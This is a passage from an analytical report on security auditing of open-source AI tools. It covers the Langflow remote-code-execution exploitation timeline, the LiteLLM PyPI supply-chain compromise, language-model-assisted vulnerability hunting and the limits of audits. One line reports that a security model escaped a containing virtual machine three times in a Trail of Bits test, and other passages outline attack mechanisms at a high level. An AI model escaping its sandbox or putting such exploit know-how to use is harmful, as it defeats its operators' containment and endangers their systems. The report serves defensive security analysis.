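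According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and the public sector. They weren't a random sample. People who answer a long questionnaire about cybersecurity probably work for organisations that take it seriously, and a change in who answered could account for part of the 27-point rise. Chance alone couldn't explain the rise, because in a random sample of this size it would shift the 2026 result by only about three percentage points either way.

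The World Economic Forum wrote the report with Accenture, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in worrying its customers. That interest doesn't explain this result very well, because the result is reassuring. It may better explain the report's emphasis on AI as a danger. The survey's most alarming figure, that 87% of respondents saw AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, measures what they believed rather than actual attacks.

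A bigger problem is that "a process in place" could mean anything from engineers reading a tool's code and testing it for a week to somebody sending the supplier a form and filing the answer. The question also covers all AI tools, including chatbots bought from large vendors, whereas an open-source project run by two volunteers has no sales staff to fill in such a form.

People can also skip the process. Installing a typical open-source AI tool takes one command, and a data scientist may run it without telling anyone in security. The head of security would still truthfully answer yes to the survey. The 64% is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the share of organisations that check any tools, and the share of tools they check could be much lower.

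### Twenty hours to the first attack on Langflow

Security checks before deployment can't find every flaw, so what happens after a new one becomes public also matters. In March 2026, a serious flaw became public in Langflow, an open-source program for building agents and other AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen.

A Langflow owner can make a workflow public, so that visitors run it without an account. The server should run only the workflow that the owner built. But a visitor's request could include a replacement definition of the workflow, with Python code inside its boxes, and the server ran that code without isolating it. A single request gave an attacker remote code execution. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) sets out what happened once the flaw became public:

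| Time (UTC) | Time since the advisory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | 0 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | Just under 20 hours | A first attacker runs a harmless command to see whether the flaw works |
| 18 March, 16:39 | 20½ hours | Sustained scanning begins |
| 18 March, 20:55 | Nearly 25 hours | An attacker starts copying environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys |

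Sysdig, a security company, knew of no public demonstration of the attack at the time, but the advisory gave enough detail to carry it out. It named the vulnerable address on the server and described how the code got in.

The company saw all this on honeypots, decoy servers it had set up within hours of the advisory. The attacks came from six internet addresses over 48 hours. Sysdig thinks four of these probably belonged to one operator and the other two to another. Honeypots hold nothing of value, so the observations don't establish that any company lost data. But the attackers must have found the decoys by scanning the internet, and the same scan would presumably have found real servers.

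Sysdig contrasts the 20 hours with a median of about 20 days for organisations to install a patch. It gives no source for the 20 days, and the comparison is uneven because it sets the earliest attack on any server against a typical owner's delay. If an attacker needed three weeks to scan the internet, many owners would patch their servers before the attacker reached them. But scanners reached several decoys in different regions within an hour of the first attempt, so owners who took 20 days probably had very little chance of patching in time.

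The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and many organisations use it to decide what to patch first. The agency added an earlier Langflow flaw, which also allowed remote code execution, in May 2025, but had still not added the new one when Sysdig published its findings on 19 March 2026. A company that waited for the entry would have started patching after the attacks began.

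None of this is specific to AI. Sysdig, citing the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks more than 83,000 CVEs, reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. Flaws from 2018 have had years to be exploited for the first time, and the late cases raise that year's median. The 2024 figure is missing such cases because flaws from that year have had much less time.

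Sysdig sells the defence it recommends most strongly, software that watches running programs for signs of attack. Its basic observation, that maintainers have to tell owners what to fix and attackers read the same text, doesn't depend on the product. Publishing less also has a drawback, since owners were slow to install the quietly released fix for BadHost.

The number of servers within an attacker's reach is harder to establish. Sysdig infers a large number of exposed Langflow servers from the project's 145,000 GitHub stars, but someone can star a project without running it. Scans, such as Xu and colleagues' daily scans for Ollama, are better evidence. X41 and two other firms offered a free scanner after BadHost so that owners could test their own servers. OSTIF reported the discovery of more vulnerable live services but didn't give a count. Each scan covers one program or one flaw, and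 some owners run several of these programs, so adding up the results wouldn't give a total for AI servers.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Installing updates quickly is the remedy for a flaw like Langflow's, but an update can also carry the attack. On 24 March 2026, a week after the Langflow advisory, attackers published two malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) give the likely sequence:

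1. Attackers compromise Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build process uses.
2. Through Trivy, they obtain a token that allows its holder to publish LiteLLM on PyPI.
3. They upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 straight to PyPI, without going through LiteLLM's own release process.
4. On each machine that installs them, the malware collects passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sends them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that has nothing to do with the project.
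5. Some of the stolen keys may let the attackers publish malicious versions of other people's packages, and the cycle starts again.

Version 1.82.8 also included a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python runs code in files of this type whenever it starts, so the malware could act even if the victim never used LiteLLM. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the compromise to PyPI, reports that someone closed the public discussion of the compromise from the project owner's account and that hundreds of bots spammed the discussion. It concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the owner's account too.

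An audit of LiteLLM's source code on GitHub that morning would not have found the malicious code, which was only in the packages on PyPI, where most people get the program. An audit the previous month would also have missed it, because neither malicious version existed yet.

Comparing a package with the source code it supposedly came from does catch this kind of attack. LiteLLM did so afterwards for its PyPI and Docker releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 and reported that they all matched. LiteLLM (2026) says that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the last 20 versions and also found no sign of compromise.

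An audit with a wider scope might have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. Gradio's auditors, for example, examined how the software is built and released. Auditors who did the same for LiteLLM could have asked why a third-party scanner had access to a token for publishing new versions. PyPI recommends replacing such tokens with Trusted Publishers, a system that gives the build service a short-lived credential. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

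Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads, while LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two download counts imply rates of roughly 780 and 1,020 a minute, so the disagreement is mainly about the time. PyPI's timeline is probably better, because PyPI runs the index and breaks the delay down into stages. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they may be affected, which is the safer advice. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated systems may fetch a package many times a day.

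Many of those systems could have avoided the malicious versions by pinning, which means naming the exact version to install. LiteLLM's official Docker image pinned its dependencies and was unaffected. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious releases to be installed.

PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that blocks any package version published within a set period, such as the last three days. This would have blocked both compromised LiteLLM versions, which were removed within hours. But if a fix for Langflow had been released with the advisory, a three-day cooldown would have blocked that too, leaving owners exposed when attackers were scanning after 20 hours. PyPI therefore suggests combining the cooldown with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities.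 Two common updating tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

### Why review comes late

AI tools can become popular faster than anyone can arrange an audit. According to Alpha-Omega, many of the 25 projects that Ada Logics reviewed gained tens of thousands of GitHub stars in a few months. The ExecuTorch audit took more than five months from the first day of work to the final report, after the funding and scope had been settled. A funder who started arranging an audit on the day OpenClaw became famous could hardly have had a report before the summer.

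The code also changes during review. CIRCL's copy of the advisory for the vLLM login bypass points to the source code of version 0.14.0, and the fix arrived in version 0.22.0. An operator who reads the findings has to work out which still apply, and the software now includes new code that no auditor has seen.

The pressure to publish explains some of these security flaws. Checking configuration files for hostile input, for example, would have added nothing to the YOLOv7 paper. But Ollama and OpenClaw, which were never research projects, also had unsafe defaults, so making tools convenient for new users seems to have much the same effect.

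Maintainers often lack the time to deal with what a review finds, as vLLM's reply to OSTIF's offer of an audit showed. An audit takes maintainers weeks of work even when someone else pays for it. OSTIF says Starlette's maintainer was handling BadHost alongside many other security reports, and asks readers to donate to him.

Money doesn't fully explain when audits happen. ExecuTorch belongs to PyTorch, one of the best-supported projects in the field, yet it went over two years without an audit. Safetensors was audited within months, perhaps because it is a small library and three organisations wanted to depend on it. An audit seems to happen sooner when a decision, such as changing a default, can be postponed until the result is known.

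A shortage of people who understand both security and machine learning is a popular explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the World Economic Forum survey, 54% of respondents named insufficient knowledge or skills as a hurdle, but the question was about using AI for cybersecurity, not about securing AI. The shortage surely makes it harder to find flaws in how an inference server mixes customers' requests. But it can't explain why nobody had noticed Gradio's ordinary web flaws, or the memory errors that a new recruit found in Triton.

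### Is this a fair complaint?

The table shows that outside review came late for several AI tools that many people relied on, which is a problem whether or not it is unusual. The delays don't show that AI tools are worse off than other open-source software. Most software never gets an outside audit, and Heartbleed, a flaw in conventional software, prompted the idea for OSTIF.

Many deployments carry little risk. A student who runs Ollama for an afternoon on a laptop with no private files does not need a security audit. Blocking incoming connections is a good defence against an attack like the one on Langflow, where the attacker has to reach the server. It is weaker against a malicious package, which the victim's own computer downloads and runs. In the LiteLLM attack, a laptop that accepted no incoming connections could still have sent its passwords to the attackers.

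Large vendors also do their own reviews, which outsiders seldom see. These reviews have presumably removed many flaws before release, so a tool without a published audit is not necessarily unreviewed. They still miss many flaws, as outsiders' findings in ExecuTorch and NVIDIA's Triton showed.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The delay between a tool's public release and its first audit shows no clear trend. OpenClaw's was ten months, compared with five years for Gradio, but YOLOv7 and safetensors had audits just as quickly as OpenClaw in 2023. Alpha-Omega and OSTIF have more money for AI projects now than in 2023, and the vLLM and ExecuTorch audits are among the first it has funded. But both tools had been public for more than two years when those audits began.

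Organisations have probably become more careful before they deploy. The rise from 37% to 64% is too large to dismiss, even if part of it comes from a change in who answered. The 40% who repeat their assessments also have some chance of noticing when a tool changes.

The gap between deployment and security review seems to be widening in the period after a flaw becomes public. Attackers targeted Langflow less than a day after disclosure, and owners of programs built on Starlette were still running vulnerable versions after the fix was released. An organisation that assesses a tool carefully in January and then updates it monthly has done most of its checking before the flaws likely to harm it are known.

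## Audits carried out with language models

When Trail of Bits audited ExecuTorch in early 2026, a language model wrote the first draft of the fuzzing harness. A few months later, the firm was letting models search code by themselves for hours while its engineers decided which results were real. The best-documented example is Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits started in June 2026 to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The engineers use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model that OpenAI reserves for approved security work.

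### What the models do

The simplest job for a language model in an audit is to propose possible flaws. An agent reads part of a program and describes a suspected mistake, the lines involved and how someone might exploit it. In its audits, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a separate agent to look for each class of attack, then has other agents try to disprove every result.

Models also build fuzzing harnesses. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes an experiment on zlib, a compression library so heavily reviewed that another reading is unlikely to find much. Engineers told the model which class of bug to look for and let it choose the method. Within a day it had written harnesses for a dozen entry points and compiled variants of the library to reach code that the normal build leaves out. Its best harness simulated an operating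 system that accepts data more slowly than zlib tries to write it, which zlib's existing fuzz tests did not do. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its own experts would have needed two to three weeks.

Language models can also help find variants of old flaws. The team had Codex turn projects' past CVEs into Semgrep rules, each of which had to flag the vulnerable version of the code but not the patched one. The rules found 11 possible variants across several projects.

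Finally, models help auditors compare two implementations of one standard. If two cryptography libraries read the same certificate differently, at least one of them is probably wrong, unless the standard is vague, as it was about duplicate names in safetensors headers. The comparison requires code that connects each library to a common test, which is tedious to write. OpenAI says that Codex wrote this code and that the team had results within days, instead of the weeks or months such work used to take. The comparisons found several problems with certificates and one with encryption in a widely used Python library.

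### A search of the Rust compiler

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) explains how one engineer, Kevin Valerio, looked for flaws in the compiler for the Rust programming language:

1. A script downloads every issue that Rust's maintainers have labelled as critical.
2. A coordinating program starts a separate agent for each issue and gives it a one-sentence description of the risk.
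3. A check asks whether the original issue was a real vulnerability. If it wasn't, the search stops there.
4. The agent looks for another flaw in the compiler with the same root cause.
5. One model judges whether the candidate is a genuine security risk. A different model examines the demonstration and asks whether it could cause harm under Rust's threat model. Both must agree.
6. A person reviews the survivors. Before anyone drafts a report, the bug must be confirmed in the official code and absent from Rust's list of known issues.

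Every Rust bug Trail of Bits submitted came from this pipeline. One made the compiler produce incorrect programs, and another broke one of the language's safety guarantees. Rust 1.98 fixed both. The firm doesn't say how many candidates the judges rejected or how many of the rest failed the human review, so its account gives no false-positive rate.

The wording of the instructions makes a large difference. In one test, engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug, and it found no variants of it. When they cut the description to one sentence about the class of bug, Codex found many, and the firm reported nine of them. Simply asking for bugs in a project was among the worst instructions, because it gave the model no criterion for stopping and the model kept producing trivial results.

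Getting Codex to search thoroughly is harder. On zlib, the engineers first asked for bugs and broad coverage in one instruction, and Codex did one at the expense of the other. They then had it choose the five most promising areas, ran a separate search of each, and added an open-ended search of the rest. Codex also tends to skip code even when told to read all of it, so the firm wrote a tool, aicov, that records which lines Codex has read.

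### How much Patch the Planet has repaired

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* covers the effort's first week, when engineers worked on 19 projects, filed 51 public issues and submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers merged 37 of them. This share doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed, because some pull requests added tests or features and many flaws were handled through private channels. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours.

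By 5 November 2026, the programme had 72 codebases under review, and Trail of Bits gave these totals:

| Stage | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| No patch written yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet accepted | 207 | 10% |
| Patch accepted | 472 | 23% |

Fewer than a quarter of the issues have an accepted fix, and some of those fixes may not have reached users yet. Maintainers have accepted 70% of the patches written so far, so they don't seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 1,583 issues without an accepted fix, 87% have been confirmed but have no patch, even though the programme set out to provide patches. One likely reason is that a selected project gets an engineer for only a week, and the engineer finds more flaws than anyone could fix in that time.

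If every codebase had received one engineer-week, the programme would have found about 29 issues per engineer-week. The audits of YOLOv7, safetensors, Gradio and ExecuTorch produced between three and seven findings per engineer-week. The comparison is rough, since some projects surely got more than a week and an "issue" may be smaller than an audit finding. One maintainer mentions hundreds of bug reports, so a few large projects may account for much of the total. The increase is probably real, but these figures are too rough to measure it.

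All the counts are the firm's own, and few of them concern AI tools. OpenAI and Trail of Bits first named conventional software projects such as curl, Go and Python, and later posts added Rust, zlib and the login server Keycloak. The page with the November totals doesn't name the 72 codebases. The only AI tool publicly known to have taken part is OpenClaw, whose developers report a far better repair record than the programme's average. Most AI tools also benefit indirectly because they run on Python.

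### Least Authority's seven weeks on Zcash

The security consultancy Least Authority reports that it audited five code repositories belonging to the cryptocurrency Zcash in spring 2026, at the request of a body that funds Zcash projects. The auditors spent about two weeks building a toolkit, two to three weeks collecting leads with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and the last three weeks checking them and writing reports.

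The agents began with a broad search. Each had to find one concrete lead that wasn't already in a shared table and give evidence for it. Later searches added a threat model for the project and then specific attack scenarios. For each lead, the auditors first looked for an earlier report or fix, then tried to reproduce the problem with existing tests, new hostile inputs or a working exploit. Finally, a person read the code and the evidence and rated the impact and likelihood.

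The auditors confirmed 47 issues, of which six were high severity, 17 medium, 12 low and 12 informational. They also rejected what they call a significant number of duplicates and false positives, but they don't give the total number of leads, so readers can't calculate a confirmation rate. According to their timetable, checking and writing up the leads took at least as long as finding them, even though models helped with both.

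The toolkit also had to confine the agents, because an unattended agent that writes and runs exploits can damage the auditor's systems. When Trail of Bits asked a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to break out of the kind of virtual machine people use to contain agents, the model escaped three times.

Audit reports would be easier to compare if consultancies stated which models they used, what they asked the models to do and how many leads they discarded. Woeste announced that OSTIF would publish a policy in July 2026 on how its audit teams use AI, intended as a set of best practices for other firms. OSTIF does not appear to have published it by early November.

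### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair their own software first. Anthropic would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. In June, it announced about 150 more organisations in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The total comes from a survey of some partners, and outsiders can't check it.

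Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes more about that work. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its progress report from 22 May, covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had since checked. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were in fact high or critical. Real flaws with too high a rating were therefore about three times as common as false alarms.

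The same progress report says that serious bugs take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the 75 bugs that had been patched, out of the 530 serious ones reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

The backlog has grown since then. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic doesn't always hear about quiet fixes, so the true patched share may be somewhat higher.

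The backlog is even larger before the reporting stage. The models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those as real, but according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate includes flaws that were already known and flaws the maintainer won't fix, so a confirmed bug may give the maintainer nothing useful to do.

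*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from the vulnerability-data vendor VulnCheck, compares the 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger with the 37,966 candidates and calls the result damning. But maintainers had never received most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. The dashboard also counts 629 patches, almost three times the ledger's figure, and Anthropic should explain the difference. VulnCheck takes the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same bugs first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as cases where its own models found one bug twice.

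Neither side has published results for AI frameworks. The CVE records that Anthropic had made public by November cover conventional programs such as LibreOffice, Wireshark and the encryption library wolfSSL, but no inference server or training library. Anthropic withholds a project's name until its disclosure window closes, so the 680 may well include AI tools.

### The 45 reports to curl

People could not check the candidate findings fast enough, and in October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up. In Anthropic's own quality check of 97 high and critical findings in 48 projects, 85 met the company's standard for disclosure and one was a false alarm, according to The Geek's Russian news report *Anthropic запустила бесплатный сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода*.

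The maintainers of curl, the data transfer program that closed its bug bounty over poor AI reports, joined at the end of October. Anderegg (2026), in *On curl and Mythos*, writes that the flood of AI reports reaching curl had become almost entirely legitimate by May without slowing down. On 5 November the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, published the maintainers' verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

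| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% described a real problem, close to the rate Anthropic gives for its reviewed findings, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The one report that was completely wrong had the issue backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

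The 11% can't fairly be applied to other software, because people have examined curl more thoroughly than almost any other program. An earlier scan with Mythos had found one minor vulnerability in it. Curl's maintainers have also become stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw. Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low, so the scanner did not exaggerate their severity. A tool that had never been fuzzed, like most of the 25 AI projects in the Ada Logics review, would probably yield a larger share of serious flaws.

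The maintainers still spent several days working hard on the reports, which Stenberg complained were far too long. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often people had to work out the fix themselves. When he wrote, 11 of the bugs were still open. He said it might be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

### Why a written threat model reduces false reports

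A model can often detect from source code that a program will misbehave when given a certain input, but the code seldom shows who could supply that input. If Leafbox's repository doesn't mention that only the botanist uses the program, a model has no basis for treating the semicolon in a file name as harmless. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless given guidance.

A written threat model supplies the missing facts. For example, one Patch the Planet search covered a program that connects to Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. The agent's instructions were to assume that the attacker controls only data arriving over the network, and to reject any flaw that depends on control of the user's own settings files or command line. Without that rule, the agent could accurately report that a malicious settings file runs code, but the report would be useless because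 the owner normally writes those settings. Trail of Bits says that the security documentation of pyca/cryptography, a Python encryption library, dramatically reduced false positives for that library.

A maintainer in the programme gave the same diagnosis in a comment that Trail of Bits published. The maintainer wrote that other AI-generated reports were usually right that there was a bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), accordingly covers threat models along with security policies and rules for reporting.

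A threat model has to be accurate, because it reduces false reports by specifying which issues to ignore, and a mistake in it removes true reports too. For example, a language model that follows Ray's original instructions would dismiss Ray's missing login, as Anyscale did.

### Is finding bugs now the easy part?

Trail of Bits claims that the most demanding work now comes after a bug is found. The zlib experiment and the growing backlogs support this, and Glasswing's progress report describes the same bottleneck. Trail of Bits and the company behind Glasswing have an interest in this claim, since they sell or promote the tools that found the bugs. But Stenberg, who has nothing to sell, also found that most of the scanner's reports were accurate, and Least Authority's auditors spent as long checking findings as searching for them.

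The claim holds best for flaws that a program can demonstrate, such as a crash in a C library or a difference between two certificate readers, and less well for flaws that depend on how people use a product. An AI system that repeats a false medical claim from an uploaded document doesn't crash, so an agent that relies on crashes would miss this flaw. Before an agent could detect it, someone would have to decide that such an answer counts as a failure.

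Calling such an audit "easy" also overlooks the skill of the person in charge. In the zlib experiment, the engineers chose a class of bug that is dangerous in a compression library before the search began. The model then found a real crash but set it aside because no normal program would trigger it. Trail of Bits acknowledges that weaker models tend to report such crashes, and that even a capable model will produce a lot of noise without strict rules about what counts as a finding.

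Even after a person has confirmed a flaw, the parties may rate its severity differently. A maintainer who trusts an inflated rating can spend time on a harmless crash that should have gone to fixing a login bypass. The overload extends beyond individual projects. Saini reports in *Security and Vendor response* that GitHub made more than 6,000 advisory decisions a month in the spring of 2026 and still received more than it could review.

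### Attackers with the same models

Attackers can use these methods with much less follow-up work than auditors. They don't have to write a clear report, agree on a severity or design a patch that preserves other features. They can discard many false leads and keep the one exploit that works. The zlib experiment worried Trail of Bits because people without the expertise to build a fuzzing campaign can now have a model build one.

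Restricting a single model gives defenders only a short lead. A month after Glasswing began, Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model matched Mythos, although it needed more help from its user.

There is little sign so far that attackers are exploiting the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck credits the company with finding 442 CVEs and knows of attacks on two of them. This is mildly reassuring about the published flaws, but these figures don't show what attackers are finding themselves or what they would do with the thousands of flaws that have no patch.

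Attackers can also use a patch to work out the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Saini says companies have responded by sharing fixes privately first. Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, gives members of its coalition repaired versions before the public gets them. Big subscribers are therefore protected sooner than researchers running the free version. None of the companies publishes how long the public waits or what share of the fixes reaches the original project.

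One way to ease the backlog is to limit the code that strangers can reach, so that flaws in the rest matter less even before anyone finds them. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* covers an Anthropic study that looked for this kind of exposure in 25 projects. In OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, a stranger could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a feature that was off by default. In response, OpenSSH's developers released a version that put about 20% of the code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. Model servers could gain at least as much, since so many of them let strangers in without a password.

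## What an audit can assure

People often infer that a program is safe to use because an outside firm has audited it. The inference depends on five premises:

- The audited version is the one in use.
- The scope covered the parts that matter.
- The auditors had enough time.
- The maintainers repaired the findings.
- The user's purpose matches the one the auditors assumed.

If any of these is false, the program may be unsafe even if the auditors did their work well. In the YOLOv7 report, Crighton and colleagues describe security assessments as "time-boxed" and write that their findings "should not be considered a comprehensive list of security issues, flaws, or defects". This disclaimer is accurate, though it presumably also protects the firm if something goes wrong.

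### Where the inference fails

Software changes after an audit, and publishing the findings can make older versions more dangerous. The login bypass that X41 found in vLLM became public on 2 June, according to CERT.UG's *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API Server Authentication Bypass Allows Unauthenticated AI Inference Access (CVE-2026-48746)* (2026). A company that hasn't installed the fix can truthfully say that X41 audited vLLM, but its installation is now easier to attack than before the audit. Pinning a version doesn't always help. CVE-2026-47155, from the same month, is a vLLM flaw through which a pinned installation could load unpinned code and weights.

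The best figures on audit scope come from decentralised finance (DeFi), where programs on a blockchain hold and lend money. Many DeFi projects publish their audits, and thefts are visible on a public ledger. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 security incidents from the first half of 2026. Of the affected projects, 68 had a public audit from before the attack. The attacker's route was outside the scope of every audit in 46 of these cases, within the scope of at least one in 20, and unclear in two.

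The out-of-scope attacks accounted for 94% of the money lost in those 68 incidents, or 72% without the two largest thefts. The dataset was published by ack3, a security company, and such firms have an interest in showing that failures happen outside the scope of their audits. Even so, 20 attacks exploited code that an auditor had agreed to examine.

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) covers four years and reaches a similar result. Nine of the twelve largest losses at audited projects had causes that code audits don't normally cover, such as phishing and stolen keys. The other three involved the kinds of flaws auditors look for, but the code had changed since the audit, the flaw was out of scope, or the auditors hadn't followed every path through the program. A thief can turn a DeFi flaw into money much faster than a flaw in an AI tool, so these proportions may not apply to AI tools.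 But the LiteLLM compromise fits the pattern, because the attackers used a stolen publishing token rather than a mistake in the source code.

Lack of time is harder to detect, because nobody can tell from a single audit how many flaws the auditors missed. Tenable (2026) reported the leak in Gradio's login functions 19 months after Trail of Bits spent four engineer-weeks on the code. A second audit can also miss flaws. According to *Flash Crash for Cash* (2021), two firms reviewed the code of bZx, a DeFi project, and both missed a flaw that an attacker later exploited.

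Two independent audits of the same code can give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in Leafbox, another finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The true number is usually higher, because some flaws are obvious to everyone and others are hard for anyone to find. However, funders with a long queue of unaudited projects have good reason to spend the money on those instead of a second audit.

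Trail of Bits' approval of the repairs to Gradio covered only the reported issues. Auditors don't normally search for new flaws during a fix review, so they would have had no reason to notice the login leak.

Auditors can't check the last premise, because users choose their purpose after the audit. The YOLOv7 team based its threat model on a detector trained on an outside dataset and run on a server that receives pictures from the internet. A farmer who uses the same detector to watch a barn has no such server, and a carmaker faces dangers that the threat model leaves out, such as the detector failing to detect a child.

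### Reading a report as evidence

A reader can check most of these premises from the front pages of a report, before reading the findings. The YOLOv7 report is a good one to practice on.

| What to look for | What the YOLOv7 report contains | What follows for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic copy | The firm vouches only for the copy on its own publications page | Download the report from there |
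| Version examined | Commit `3b41c2c` | Compare it with the installed version |
| Dates | Code review ended on 16 June 2023, report dated 31 October | Nobody in the audit examined later changes |
| Scope | The YOLOv7 code, without third-party libraries | PyTorch and other libraries need separate evidence |
| Coverage limits | No detailed check of the models against the papers | The audit can't show that the detector works as published |
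| Effort | Two engineer-weeks on the threat model and two on the code | Enough for a targeted search |
| Repairs | No fix review in the table of contents | Assume that every finding is still open |

A commit is a saved state of a project's code, and its identifier is computed from the content, so two different states don't share one. Version and branch names are less reliable, because whoever controls a component can put different code under the same name. Hugging Face describes a finding that Gradio's build process used other people's components by such names, so their code could have been changed without anyone noticing. In a copy of the YOLOv7 repository, `git diff --stat 3b41c2c HEAD` lists every file that has changed since the version the auditors reviewed.

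The links in the YOLOv7 report's threat model lead to another commit, `84932d7`. The auditors may have linked to whichever version was convenient, and the difference may not matter, but a user who relies on the threat model should compare the two commits.

Crighton and colleagues set out to learn whether YOLOv7's libraries were up to date. None of their twelve findings is about an outdated library, and the summary contains only general advice to keep libraries current. The lack of such a finding doesn't prove that the libraries were up to date.

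*Flash Crash for Cash* recommends three figures to outsiders judging a project: the number of audits, the age of the latest one, and the total engineer-weeks. All three are quick to find, but their meaning depends on the project. Two engineer-weeks would cover much of a small library such as safetensors but very little of ExecuTorch.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Readers of an audit report have to decide what it proves. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with an assurance case, which has three parts. The claim is a statement that could be false, such as "a stranger can't run commands on the Leafbox server". The argument is the reason certain facts would make the claim true. For Leafbox, it might be that strangers' text can reach the command line in only two places, and that the program checks the text at both. The evidence might be an audit of those two checks and test results.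 If there is a third place, the argument is wrong and the claim fails, however good the evidence is.

In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Heidy Khlaaf recommends this approach to a US telecommunications agency. She led the firm's work on machine-learning assurance and had audited safety-critical systems. She objects to the agency's idea that an audit measures performance against accepted benchmarks. She argues that auditors should test a specific claim for which someone is accountable, since a high benchmark score may have nothing to do with that claim. Her example is the infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's blood. US regulators require its makers to submit a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. She considers the full process too rigorous for low-stakes AI applications.

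A claim about an AI system should also state the conditions it covers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows a way to do this from self-driving cars, whose developers define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposes describing any AI system this way, under five headings: its application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the legally protected groups it might affect, and the assets at risk.

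Assessors then go through the combinations and record each hazard. They rate its severity on a four-step scale and its frequency on a five-step scale, propose a remedy, and then rate the hazard again. They repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains. In Khlaaf's example, a hospital uses a skin-cancer classifier on patients with darker skin, although the training data contained too few such patients. The classifier may miss cancers, and she rates the hazard as critical and probable.

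A threat modeller could easily overlook the skin-cancer hazard, because it involves no attacker. Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. A code audit mainly concerns security, so a company that presents one as proof of safety is claiming more than the audit shows.

The main weakness of the proposal is the frequency rating. Engineers can measure how often a valve fails, but Khlaaf concedes that nobody has a settled method for estimating how often a learned model will fail, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Even an assessor who lists the hazards carefully therefore has to guess how often they will occur.

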